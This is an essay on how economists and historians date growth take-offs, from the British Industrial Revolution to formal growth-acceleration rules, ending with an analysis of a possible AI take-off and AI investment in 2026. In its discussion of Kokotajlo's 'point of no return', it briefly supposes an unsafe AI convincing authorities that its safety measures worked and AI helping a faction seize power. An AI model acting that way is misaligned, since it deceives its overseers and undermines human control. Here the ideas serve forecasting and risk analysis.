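With the smaller weight, total growth rises slightly in the 1770s and passes 2% only in the 1800s. With the larger weight, it nearly doubles at once and passes 2% in the 1780s. Cotton's growth rates are the same in both columns, and so are leather's.

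An error this large is easy to make when records are incomplete. Suppose cotton makes up 2% of industrial output, and the other industries with surviving records make up 18%. If a historian assumes that the remaining 80% grew as fast as the recorded industries, cotton's weight rises to 2 out of 20, or 10%. Cotton is well documented because customs officers recorded raw cotton, while nobody counted the output of goods such as chairs. Critics thought the older index of British industrial output, by the German economist Walther Hoffmann, gave cotton too much weight in much this way.

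Measured growth also depends on the prices used. Cotton goods became much cheaper, so their growth counts for more when output is valued at early prices, as it did with Soviet machinery. Deane and Cole calculated real growth for 1801–31 by dividing money incomes by a price index, which in Crafts's view fell too steeply after the Napoleonic Wars. If true prices fell by one percentage point a year less than the index, real growth was one point a year lower than they estimated.

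### Berg and Hudson's objection

The revised figures convinced many economic historians that British growth had sped up gradually. Berg and Hudson (1990) argued in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* that Crafts had missed an industrial revolution because he was looking for a jump in the national growth rate, and that his figures were too weak to rule one out.

Crafts's weights relied on estimates of how many people worked in each occupation. These came largely from burial records, which contain little about the work of women and children. Peter Lindert, who helped compile the estimates, warned that the totals for industry, agriculture and commerce could be wrong by as much as 60%. Crafts's sample of industries left out food processing, metal wares, furniture, chemicals and engineering. He had so little evidence on services that he assumed their productivity had grown no faster than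 industry's. Berg and Hudson concluded that his figures probably understated growth.

They were right about the margins of error, but missing industries can bias an index either way, as the cotton example shows. Raising Crafts's growth rate for 1780–1801 from 0.35% to Deane and Cole's 1.08% would also require industries producing a tenth of national output to have grown about seven percentage points a year faster than he assumed.

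Berg and Hudson also argue that technical change and growth are different things, a point that doesn't depend on errors in the data. They cite the economic historian Joel Mokyr's observation that paper-making mechanised while growing slowly, whereas coal mining grew at a respectable rate with mostly manual methods. Crafts estimated that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by only 0.2% a year in 1760–1801 and 0.4% in 1801–31, and that cotton may have supplied half of the gain. He saw cotton as a small modern sector in a mostly traditional economy. Berg and Hudson replied that modern and traditional work were often parts of the same business. Cotton manufacturers spun yarn by steam in a factory and sent it out to handloom weavers working at home. In West Yorkshire, woollen artisans jointly built mills for some processes and did the rest in their own workshops.

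They also gave reasons why productivity figures might stay low during a rapid transformation. Workers had to learn new skills, early machines broke down and soon became obsolete, and an index cannot easily include goods that did not exist in its first year. Productivity growth seems to have followed the rise in patents by about forty years.

The wool industry is their best example of how national totals can hide fast regional growth. British output of wool textiles rose by 150% over the eighteenth century, or 0.9% a year, which does not suggest a revolution. But Yorkshire's share rose from about 20% to about 60%, so its output must have grown more than sevenfold, or by 2% a year, while output in the rest of the country rose by only a quarter.

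Crafts and Harley answered their critics in 1992. They kept their estimates of slow national growth but argued that fundamental change could still have taken place. In their view, a few industries could be transformed while most workers carried on much as before, and the effect on output per head became strong only in the second quarter of the nineteenth century. In the figures they relied on, farming's share of employment fell from 48% in 1760 to 19% in 1861, while output per head rose by only about 0.5% a year.

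The two sides therefore disagreed less than they seemed to. Crafts and Harley's approach is still better for dating, because other historians can recalculate a growth rate with different weights. Berg and Hudson gave good reasons to look for the change in regions, workshops and families, but they offered no rule that two historians could use to settle on a decade.

### Tests for a break

The growth rates in a table also depend on where the historian divides the periods. Statistical tests can narrow that choice, but the historian still has to decide what kind of change to look for.

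Crafts, Stephen Leybourne and Terence Mills (1989) modelled British industrial production with a trend growth rate that each year equals the previous year's rate plus a small random change. The method estimates how much of each movement in output was lasting and how much was temporary. It produces a curve of growth rates, so a historian who wants a date still has to decide how high the curve must rise. Berg and Hudson mention an analysis of seven European countries in which Crafts found a prolonged rise in trend growth only in Britain and Hungary. They took this as evidence that either the figures or the criterion was poor, since Germany and Russia plainly industrialised.

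Greasley and Oxley (1994), in *Structural change and unit root testing*, looked for a change in how long shocks to industrial output lasted. Suppose a new machine raises output 5% above its trend. Output returns to its old path within a few years if the series is trend-stationary, but if it is difference-stationary, the extra 5% is permanent and later growth builds on it. A unit-root test checks which description fits better. Greasley and Oxley found three phases between 1700 and 1913. Shocks were permanent only in the middle one, 1780–1851, which they identified as the British Industrial Revolution. *Technological Epochs and British Industrial Production* (Greasley and Oxley, 1996) also found that shocks lasted much longer during the Industrial Revolution than in the twentieth century.

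Crafts and Mills disagree, mainly about the shape of the trend. When they fit a straight line to industrial output in 1782–1851, they cannot reject permanent shocks either. But industrial growth sped up and then slowed down during the nineteenth century, so output stayed on one side of any straight line for decades, and this bend can look like permanent shocks in a test. With a curved trend for 1782–1913, the test statistic goes from −3.35 to −5.90, which is strong evidence that shocks were temporary. They also think a large rise in trend growth is what marks an industrial revolution. This is closer to what economic historians mean by a take-off than permanent shocks are, since a stagnant economy can have permanent shocks too.

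Their own method fits a series of straight lines to the logarithm of output, so that each slope is a growth rate. The table leaves out the breaks they put at the start and end of the Black Death.

| Series, 1270–1913 | Breaks | Trend growth in successive periods after the Black Death, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Output per head | 1663, 1707, 1822 | 0.03, 0.84, 0.27, 1.03 |
| Industrial output per head | 1663, 1822 | 0.15, 0.63, 1.62 |
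| Total output | 1476, 1781 | −0.15, 0.60, 2.04 |
| Total industrial output | 1446, 1781 | −0.20, 0.67, 2.66 |

In Broadberry's figures, growth in total output sped up in 1781, and growth in output per head sped up 41 years later, in 1822. British population was growing fast by the 1780s, and for some decades most of the extra output went to supporting more people. Historians using these figures will therefore date the Industrial Revolution differently depending on which measure they choose.

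These dates depend partly on judgment. Crafts and Mills chose them by eye, starting from Broadberry's description of the period, and then checked that nearby years did not fit better. David Greasley and two co-authors (2013) used a computer to search for exactly two breaks in the same figures, extended to 2011, and found them in 1582 and 1853.

The small margins of error also depend on fitting straight-line trends. Crafts and Mills put trend growth of output per head after 1822 at between 0.97 and 1.09% a year, with 95% confidence. When they used a flexible trend that could bend at any time, the standard error was about 0.8 percentage points, so no two periods differed significantly, and even Victorian growth was not significantly above zero. They reasonably regard this as a weakness of the flexible method, but it means that the volatile annual figures cannot be used to date the speed-up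 without an assumption about how trends behave.

### English productivity since 1250

Output figures for the Middle Ages require many guesses about farming and trade. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English productivity from wages and population, which they consider some of the best-measured series over such a long period. In the simplest version of their model,

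*w* = *φ* + *a* − *αl*

where *w* is the logarithm of the real wage, *a* of productivity and *l* of the number of workers, and *φ* is a constant. More people on the same land means that each extra worker adds less output, so wages fall. The number *α* says by how much.

To estimate *α*, they use the Black Death of 1348, which cut the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an *α* of 0.70. At that value, a 10% rise in population would lower wages by about 6.5% if productivity stayed the same. If wages held steady despite that rise, productivity must have risen by about 7%.

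By the 1630s, after three centuries of plague and recovery, English wages and population were both almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity can hardly have changed. Over the rest of the seventeenth century, wages became higher than a population of that size would previously have allowed.

The table gives average productivity growth, in % per decade, in three versions of the model.

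| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From about 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| With capital | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| With capital, and land becoming less important after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. Before steam, energy came mostly from land, as wood for burning and fodder for animals. Coal removed that limit, and they estimate that land's importance in production, measured by *α*, fell by about half between 1760 and 1860. Population growth then depressed wages less, so less productivity growth can explain the rise in wages. The other versions, which are also defensible, count the reduced dependence on land as productivity growth. This is why they show such a large jump in 1810 and make the Industrial Revolution look like a sharp break in productivity.

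Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the date of the first break by searching between 1550 and 1800, but they assumed the second break, in 1810. In an earlier draft of *When Did Growth Begin?*, the faster phase starts in 1770. In the version that Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) quoted, growth in the first phase was 4% a decade, twice the published figure. The start date of 1600 did not change between drafts.

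The break most likely came in the decade of 1600, but this is not certain. The simplest model gives a 59% probability that it came before 1640, just before the English Civil War, and a 73% probability that it came before 1680. 1600 is also the most likely date in the fuller versions. The date matters to historians because many economists have credited growth to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and made property more secure. If productivity was already growing by then, the Revolution cannot have started that growth, though it may have helped it continue.

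Bouscasse and colleagues suggest several earlier causes. Henry VIII had seized and sold the monasteries' land, printing had made books cheap and spread literacy, and overseas trade was expanding. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Bouscasse and colleagues do not test these explanations against one another, and a date uncertain by several decades could not distinguish between them.

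A growth rate of 2% a decade is also small enough that other slow changes could be mistaken for it. The model assumes that employers paid workers what their labour added to output, or at least a constant share of it. If that share had risen from 80% to 90% over a century as workers became freer, the model would show productivity growth of 1.2% a decade even if there was none. Bouscasse and colleagues expect any such bias to be small because the change was probably slow. They also made an estimate assuming that people worked more days each year after 1600, which raised productivity growth slightly but did not change its start date.

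Gregory Clark estimated English productivity from wages, rents and returns on capital, and found it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500. They attribute part of the difference between the estimates to an error in Clark's best-known series, which created a false fall of more than 20% in the 1540s, and the rest to differences in data and method.

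Productivity growth may have become lasting in about 1600, which is compatible with the 1663 break in output per head. Population was still growing in the early seventeenth century, which held down output per head while productivity rose. Population then stopped growing for several decades, and output per head rose quickly. But productivity growth was still slow, since at 2% a decade, output from the same resources takes 350 years to double.

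### One accelerating curve?

Nielsen (2016), in *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Absence of Takeoffs*, argues that no take-off occurred. He argues that output in the world and its main regions followed a hyperbola, *S* = 1/(*a* − *kt*), where *S* is output, *t* is the year, and *a* and *k* are constants. On this curve the growth rate equals *kS*, so it rises in proportion to output. The curve looks flat for centuries and then very steep, although the same equation holds throughout.

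In a companion paper, *Puzzling properties of the historical growth rate of income per capita explained* (Nielsen, 2016), he gives the constants for world output. They imply growth of 0.1% a year in 1000, 0.2% in 1500, 0.6% in 1820 and 1.3% in 1900, and infinite output in 1979. Nielsen accepts that growth has recently moved to a slower path, so it has already departed from the single curve at least once.

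Nielsen is right that a smooth acceleration can look sudden on a graph. But the Maddison data he uses have world figures for only six dates up to 1820, and many of the early values are rough guesses. He admits to large gaps before 1500 but sees none around the supposed take-offs, even though there is no world figure between 1700 and 1820, when a take-off around 1750 or 1780 would have happened. A curve through so few points cannot rule out a take-off then.

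The annual British figures fit his account badly. Hyperbolic growth never slows, but trend growth of British output per head fell by two thirds after 1707, and growth of total output peaked in the 1850s.

### British dates by criterion

The table compares these dates with those from the other criteria. Several fall in the early 1780s, but they are not independent, because they all depend heavily on industrial output, of which cotton was the fastest-growing part. If take-off means lasting growth in output per head, Broadberry's figures date it to either 1663, when such growth began, or 1822, when it reached 1% a year.

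| Criterion | British date | What the date depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity starts to grow | about 1600 | wages reflecting what workers produced |
| Output per head starts to grow | 1663 | straight-line trends, with breaks chosen by eye |
| Preconditions in place | 1750s to about 1820 | which milestones count |
| Shocks to industrial output become permanent | 1780 | a straight trend |
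| Total output and industrial output speed up | 1781 | counting population growth |
| Rapid spread of a leading industry | 1780s | choosing cotton |
| Output per head grows by over 1% a year, Deane and Cole | 1780–1801 | index weights and prices |
| The same, Broadberry and colleagues | 1822 | straight-line trends, with breaks chosen by eye |
| Steam adds most to growth | 1850–70 | leaving out spillovers |
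| Net investment reaches 10% of national product | 1860s | estimates of income and depreciation |
| Single accelerating curve | none | six data points before 1830 |

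## How soon can a growth-rate rule recognise a take-off?

Historians of Britain had to choose index weights, and some picked the breaks in growth by eye. Economists who study growth since 1950 have yearly figures for more than a hundred countries, so they can apply one written rule to all of them. The rule defines a growth acceleration as a rise in the growth rate that meets stated conditions on size and duration, and economists can count how many of the accelerations it finds turn out to last. Because the rule specifies a duration, anyone can work out in advance the shortest possible delay in recognising an acceleration.

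### Eight years of faster growth

Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005), in *Growth Accelerations*, wrote the best-known rule. An economy starts to accelerate in year *t* if it meets three conditions:

1. Output per person grows by at least 3.5% a year over the eight years from *t* to *t* + 7.
2. That rate is at least 2 percentage points higher than the rate over the eight years ending in *t*.
3. Output per person in *t* + 7 is at least as high as in any year up to *t*.

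The third condition excludes economies that are only recovering from a war or a slump. If several neighbouring years qualify, the start is the year where a bend in the trend best fits the figures.

"Growth Accelerations" identifies 83 accelerations that began between 1957 and 1992, in 60 of the 106 countries it covers. A typical country had about a 25% chance of starting one in any decade. The list includes South Korea in 1962 and China in 1978, but also the United States in 1961 and Britain in 1982, which are not usually considered take-offs. They qualify because the rule requires growth to speed up, whether or not the country was stagnating before.

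Hausmann and colleagues admit that their thresholds are arbitrary. The table shows how many accelerations they found when they changed one threshold at a time.

| Change to the rule | Accelerations found |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
| 5-year periods | 125 |
| 10-year periods | 37 |
| Growth of at least 3% | 90 |
| Growth of at least 4% | 68 |
| Rise of at least 1.5 points | 93 |
| Rise of at least 2.5 points | 67 |

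The length of the period over which growth is measured matters most, and it also determines how long the rule takes to recognise a take-off. The latest start that Hausmann and colleagues could date was 1992, 13 years before they published.

This formula always gives the same date for the same figures, but different data sources can give different dates. Hausmann and colleagues repeated their search with World Bank data and could check 53 of the accelerations. Twenty kept the same date, 15 moved by one or two years, 5 moved further, and 13 disappeared. China's start moved from 1978 to 1981. Britain's acceleration disappeared because growth after 1982 was 3.49% a year instead of 3.5%. The largest discrepancy was for Haiti after 1990, where output per person grew by 12.7% a year in one source and fell by 5.0% a year in the other.

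### How many accelerations lasted

For 69 of the accelerations, later figures cover roughly the next ten years. In 37 of these (54%), output per person kept growing by at least 2% a year, about the long-run average of rich countries. It grew more slowly in 16 and fell in the other 16. So even after the full eight years, the chance that rapid growth would continue was only slightly better than half.

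Argentina qualified in 1990, with growth of 6.1% a year. An economist could have confirmed the acceleration in 1998, once the figures for 1997 were out. A depression also began in 1998, and by 2002 output per person had fallen by about a fifth.

Other information did little to shorten the wait. Only 14.5% of accelerations came with or soon after a broad economic reform, and fewer than one reform in five led to an acceleration. Changes of political regime preceded about half of all accelerations, but only 14% of such changes led to one. Investment's share of output rose by about 15% on average, for example from 20% to 23%, which is far less than the doubling that Rostow expected.

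The causes were slightly more useful for judging which accelerations would last. Accelerations that followed a sharp rise in export prices relative to import prices tended to fade, while economic reform made a lasting acceleration more likely.

### Rules that start from stagnation

In *Takeoffs*, Aizenman and Spiegel (2007) wanted to leave out countries that were already growing, such as China in 1990, so their rule first requires five years of stagnation, in which output per person grows by less than 1% a year on average. The country takes off if growth then averages more than 3% a year over five consecutive years, within ten years of the stagnation.

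They found 241 episodes of stagnation between 1950 and 2000, and 131 of them (54%) led to take-offs. Of the take-offs whose length they could classify, 46% lasted eight years or more. The share was 32% in sub-Saharan Africa and 47% in South and East Asia. Take-offs were less likely to last in countries that depended heavily on commodities. This rule can confirm a take-off after five years, three years sooner than the rule of Hausmann and colleagues, but more than half of the classified take-offs it confirms last less than eight years.

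It also has no condition about passing an earlier peak, so a country can qualify by recovering from a war.

Aizenman and Spiegel count a take-off as over in the first year when average growth since its start drops below 3%. If a country grows by 8% a year for ten years and then stops growing, its average stays above 3% for another sixteen years. This may be why they list the Congo as one of three countries whose take-offs lasted thirty years or more, even though in Hausmann and colleagues' figures Congolese output per person fell after the boom of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

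Easterly (2006), in *Reliving the 1950s*, set a much stricter test. He was examining the claim that a large amount of foreign aid could move poor countries from stagnation to permanent growth, so he required growth between −0.5% and 0.5% a year in one long period, and above 1.5% a year in every later one. After 1820, his periods lasted about 25 to 50 years, depending on which years Maddison's figures covered.

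Japan was the only rich country to qualify. Britain did not, because its growth rose from 0.3% a year in 1700–1820 to only 1.3% in 1820–70, and stayed below 1.5% until 1960. Five of 44 developing countries qualified: Hong Kong, India, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. Easterly then widened the first range to between −1% and 1% and raised the second threshold to 2%. China, Indonesia, Taiwan and Vietnam now qualified, but Hong Kong, India and Singapore no longer did. When he kept his original thresholds but used a break test to choose the dates, the only take-off among 139 countries was Costa Rica's in 1945.

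Easterly concluded that abrupt and permanent take-offs are rare, and that growth in the rich countries mostly sped up gradually. His results support this, but they don't reliably show which countries took off, because his list changed with each version of the rule.

Nobody can confirm that growth is permanent either. Mexico's growth rate rose from −0.2% a year in 1820–70 to 2.2% in 1870–1913, while Japan's rose from 0.2% to 1.5%. With these figures, an economist in 1913 would have counted both as take-offs and probably had more confidence in Mexico's. Mexico's growth rate then fell to 0.8% a year for 1913–50.

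### Twenty-five years at 1%

In *The Stages of Economic Growth Revisited*, Costa, Kehoe and Raveendranathan (2016) say that a country has taken off once its output per working-age person has grown by an average of 1% a year for 25 years. They took this benchmark from Britain between 1823 and 1848. That period starts one year after the 1822 break in Broadberry's figures, but even a historian with perfect statistics could not have applied the rule until 1848.

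The rule dates China's take-off to 1966 and India's to 1970. Each date marks the end of a 25-year period, so China's growth is measured from 1941. That period includes the Second World War, the civil war and the famine after the Great Leap Forward, but growth in the other years was fast enough to keep average annual growth above 1%. Growth of 1% a year adds up to only 28% over 25 years, so one good decade can be enough for a country to qualify.

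By 2010, only seven countries had never met this standard. A country that has taken off counts as having failed only if its growth then averages less than 1% over another 25 years, so it takes as long to identify a failure as a take-off.

The table compares the four rules. Growth rates are yearly averages per person, or per working-age person for Costa and colleagues. The waits exclude the time statisticians take to publish the figures.

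| Rule | Growth before | Growth required | Cases found | Share that lasted | Shortest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aizenman and Spiegel | under 1% for 5 years | over 3% for 5 years | 131 | 46% for 8 years or more | 5 years |
| Hausmann and colleagues | at least 2 points lower | 3.5% for 8 years | 83 | 54% grew by 2% or more over the next decade | 8 years |
| Costa and colleagues | any | 1% for 25 years | all but 7 countries by 2010 | – | 25 years |
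| Easterly, first version | −0.5% to 0.5% | over 1.5% permanently | Japan and 5 of 44 developing countries | all, by definition | no limit |

### Why a bigger jump takes less time to see

These waits are long partly because growth varies so much from year to year. Suppose growth has averaged 2% for a long time, with independent yearly fluctuations that have a standard deviation of *σ* percentage points. If the average then rises by *d* percentage points, the rise exceeds two standard errors, a common test of significance, after about (2*σ*/*d*)² years.

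Annual growth in American output per person has had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points since the Second World War. A 2-point rise in the growth rate would therefore take about four years to detect, and a 1-point rise about sixteen. In a poor country where growth fluctuates twice as much, a 2-point rise would take sixteen years to detect. A 10-point rise would be detectable in the first year in almost any country.

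Hausmann and colleagues chose not to test for statistical significance, because such a test could classify two countries with identical accelerations differently if one had a more volatile economy. A significance test also shows only whether growth has changed, so a boom that is about to collapse can easily pass it. But the formula means that an AI take-off could be recognisable much sooner than past take-offs if it raised growth by far more than they did.

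### Four years before one

Christiano's 2018 rule is about changes of that size. It calls a take-off slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years requires growth of 18.9% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, close to recent world growth, doubling takes 23 years. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should similarly come before a two-year one, which means growth of 9.1% a year before growth of 41.4%.

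These rates are far higher than any economic historians have studied. One of the fastest accelerations that Hausmann and colleagues found was in Botswana, where output per person grew by 11.7% a year from 1969 as diamond mines opened. Adding population growth puts the growth of total output at only around 15% a year, in a country that then had well under a million people.

The rule classifies the speed of a take-off but does not date its start. Observers could call a take-off slow as soon as the four-year doubling was complete, but could be sure it was fast only after output had doubled within a year.

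AI Impacts found two past cases that would count as fast on a longer timescale, in which world output doubled in *n* years without ever having doubled in 4*n* years before that. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and had probably never before doubled in as little as 24,000 years. It doubled again between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years.

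A third case nearly qualified. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery.

By this rule, the Industrial Revolution was a slow take-off. The evidence for the two fast ones is very weak. Estimates of world output before modern times are largely guesses about population, and those for the millennia in question are too far apart in time to show how quickly output doubled in between. AI Impacts also added a note in May 2020 that its spreadsheet was temporarily wrong. At most, the search suggests that fast take-offs are not impossible.

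### A worked example

Suppose AI initially produces 1% of world output and its output triples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. The table sets initial world output at 100.

| Year | AI output | Other output | Total | Growth in the year, % | Multiple of the total four years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 3 | 102 | 105 | 5 | – |
| 2 | 9 | 105 | 114 | 9 | – |
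| 3 | 27 | 108 | 135 | 19 | – |
| 4 | 81 | 111 | 192 | 42 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 243 | 115 | 358 | 86 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 729 | 118 | 847 | 137 | 7.4 |

Output does not quite double between years 0 and 4, so the first four-year doubling in the table runs from year 1 to year 5. The first one-year doubling runs from year 5 to year 6. The take-off is slow, but the four-year doubling ends only as the one-year doubling begins. If output were measured continuously, the four-year doubling would end about two months before the one-year doubling began.

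The starting share of 1% doesn't affect this gap, because a smaller share would delay both doublings equally. The gap depends on how fast AI output grows. If output multiplied by 2.5 each year, the four-year doubling would be complete about a year before the one-year doubling started. If it multiplied by 4, the one-year doubling would start about four months before the four-year doubling was complete, and the take-off would count as fast. The dividing line is at about 3.2. Nobody can forecast the growth of AI output accurately enough to say whether it will be above or below that line, and people living through the two cases would hardly notice the difference.

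They would also have little warning. Growth of 5% in year 1 could look like just a very good year. Growth of 9% in year 2 would be a clear sign of something new, but the first one-year doubling would start only two or three years later. The blog post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* is about this possibility. One participant in the discussion of the post found it easy to imagine AI adding trillions of dollars of value well before it became superintelligent, if current growth rates continued for another five to ten years. Another described a path on which the value of AI doubles every year and world output first doubles within a year in 2033. That doubling is only approximate, because the rest of the economy grows more slowly and output would always fall slightly short of doubling.

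The example leaves out two things that could slow growth considerably. It adds AI output to other output as if neither needed the other, but AI might depend on machines, materials or human work that cannot triple every year. It also keeps prices constant. If the price of AI services fell by two thirds each time their quantity tripled, the money spent on them would not grow. If other prices stayed the same, AI's share of spending would stay close to 1%, and a growth index with up-to-date weights would rise by less than 5% a year. The weight given to cheap cotton was so important in measuring British industrial output for the same reason.

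### Could the decisive events come first?

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and the corresponding author of AI Impacts' search for precedents, objects to using output at all. He argues that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different capabilities and follow them after different delays, so there is no strong reason to expect them to arrive together.

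He gives several ways the point of no return could come first. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and firms have to design products and build factories, but a single system costing a million dollars a day to run might be enough to guide a political faction to power. An unsafe AI system might only need to convince the authorities that its safety measures had worked. Rival governments could also keep their best systems secret instead of selling them, which would limit the effect on output.

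For the same reason, he thinks Christiano's rule could misclassify a take-off. In one of his scenarios, research advances steadily and everybody is alarmed about AI for years, but firms are slow to adopt it. As a result, growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period at 30%, and the take-off counts as fast under Christiano's rule. In another scenario, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thinking. The point of no return soon passes, but the system is too expensive to change the economy much. This take-off would count as slow under the rule because output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

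Kokotajlo would define a slow take-off by conditions in the period before the point of no return, such as whether there are smaller failures to learn from, whether people are aware of the risk, and whether several projects are close to the lead. He admits that this definition is imprecise, but prefers it to a precise measure of the wrong thing. That choice is reasonable for planning how to prevent a disaster, but less helpful for dating a take-off, because two observers could easily disagree about whether people were aware enough of the risk, and they might recognise the point of no return only long afterwards, if at all.

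Kokotajlo considers the objection that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be disastrous, so some effect on growth should come first. He replies that a noticeable acceleration might require automating something like 30% of human tasks (the figure is a guess), and that those tasks could well include enough to cause a point of no return. He accepts that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better measure than world output, since investors can react before the economy does. He also says that growth could speed up years before the point of no return, and that his arguments are not conclusive.

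His historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although on his reading world growth picked up much later. In the comments on another version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader replied that growth was already unusually fast by then. The population of the United Kingdom grew 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Even the lower rate, sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000, would have increased the population about 4,000-fold, whereas the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold.

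Kokotajlo answered that world output had grown as fast in some earlier periods, so an observer might have dismissed the growth before 1700 as noise or recovery. He still believed the point of no return had passed by the time the change was clear, but he conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought. Both imagined an observer with population and output figures that nobody had in 1700.

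## What do Rostow's three criteria say about AI in 2026?

Even the quickest growth-rate rule needs five years of data, and AI spending began rising steeply only in 2024. Economists can apply Rostow's three criteria sooner because these concern supposed causes of growth: investment, a fast-growing industry, and institutions that can exploit it. But Rostow meant them for countries leaving stagnation, and he dated the American take-off to the 1840s. Applying them to the United States in 2026 means asking whether AI is starting a second take-off in economic output in a country that has long been rich.

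### AI spending and the investment rate

Rostow required net investment to rise from about 5% of national income to over 10%. The figures people usually quote for AI are the gross capital expenditure of a few large technology firms on data centres, chips and related equipment. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up this spending for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

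The table compares their totals with all American private fixed investment, which covers housing, business buildings, equipment, software and research. The official shares up to 2025 come from *Shares of gross domestic product* on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Year | Five firms' capital expenditure, $bn | The same, % of US GDP | All US private fixed investment, % of GDP |
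|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6 | 17.9 |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8 | 17.8 |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2 | 17.7 |
| 2026 | 755 (forecast) | 2.4 (forecast) | about 18.5 (third quarter) |

Between 2022 and 2025, the composition of American private investment changed, while its total fell slightly as a share of GDP. The five firms' spending doubled as a share of GDP. If they had spent all of that money in the United States, other private investment would have fallen from 17.3% of GDP to 16.5%.

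Wachter and Wachter's figures imply that total private investment is about 17.5% of GDP in 2026, because they assume that investment and GDP both grow by 3% a year. Official US figures show that investment has grown faster than GDP. According to FRED's *Fixed Private Investment*, it reached an annual rate of $6.14 trillion in the third quarter, 8.5% more than in the last quarter of 2025. Growth rates in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) and its releases for the two previous quarters imply that GDP at current prices grew by about 5% over the same period. The investment rate therefore rose by about 0.6 percentage points, to roughly 18.5%. The level could be wrong by a few tenths of a point, because this calculation combines figures from before and after an annual revision, but the rise is fairly clear.

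The rise is also small. The gross rate was higher in 1979 (19.9%) and in 2000 (19.4%). It rose by 4.1 points between 1991 and 2000, but the faster growth of the late 1990s did not last. Anyone who looked for a doubling of the gross rate would date an American take-off to the 1940s, when private investment went from 4.0% of GDP in 1943 to 15.1% in 1947 as the economy returned to civilian production.

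Other investment has been weak. Spending on business structures fell from 3.0% of GDP to 2.7% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, despite the new data centres (FRED). Companies' equipment spending would have shrunk without AI, according to a calculation by the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics reported in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026).

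AI probably caused part of this weakness. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, writes that data centres squeezed out home building, which fell at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the fall to high mortgage rates instead. Both explanations could be right. An opinion column, National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, describes a shortage of construction workers and a common view that AI borrowing has pushed up interest rates, though the columnist doubts that view.

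### The net rate

By Rostow's net measure, the United States is still below his lower threshold. Net private investment was running at $1,162 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Net domestic investment*. That was about 4.5% of net national product, which FRED's *Net national product* puts at $26,011 billion for the same quarter. Net investment rose to $1,248 billion in early 2026, still less than 5% of net product. Including government investment would raise these figures somewhat.

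Judged only by the level of its net investment rate, the United States, the richest large economy in the world, would not yet have reached take-off under Rostow's rule. The rate is low because most American gross investment replaces worn-out capital. Reaching 10% would take about $1.4 trillion more net investment a year, nearly twice the gross amount that the five firms planned to spend in 2026.

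AI equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete unusually quickly. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI capital needs replacing each year, compared with 7% of other capital. By their figures, the five firms had capital worth about $620 billion before the boom. Adding each year's spending and subtracting a quarter of the existing stock gives about $900 billion at the end of 2025. Replacement would take about $225 billion of the $755 billion in spending for 2026, leaving about $530 billion of net investment, or 1.7% of GDP.

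If the firms' gross investment stayed at $755 billion a year, their net investment would fall by a quarter each year, because more of the money would go to replacement. AI can therefore raise the national net investment rate for long only if spending keeps growing.

Investment therefore does not meet Rostow's condition, which would require the net rate to more than double. The gross rate has risen by less than a percentage point.

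### What the 2.4% measures

The 2.4% figure is worldwide spending divided by American output, because the firms report totals for all countries. If a quarter of the spending were abroad, domestic spending would be 1.8% of American output. GDP has also grown faster than Wachter and Wachter assumed, which lowers the 2026 figure from 2.4% to about 2.3%.

Some of the money is also not for AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and all five firms were building ordinary cloud computing capacity long before the boom. Subtracting the 0.6% of GDP that they spent in 2022 gives a rough estimate of the increase due to AI.

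Other omissions make the figure too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) points out that large technology firms increasingly lease data-centre capacity, which makes their reported capital expenditure harder to interpret. The five-firm total also leaves out xAI and four specialist data-centre companies, which spent about $38 billion in 2025. Including them would raise that year's share from 1.2% to nearly 1.4%.

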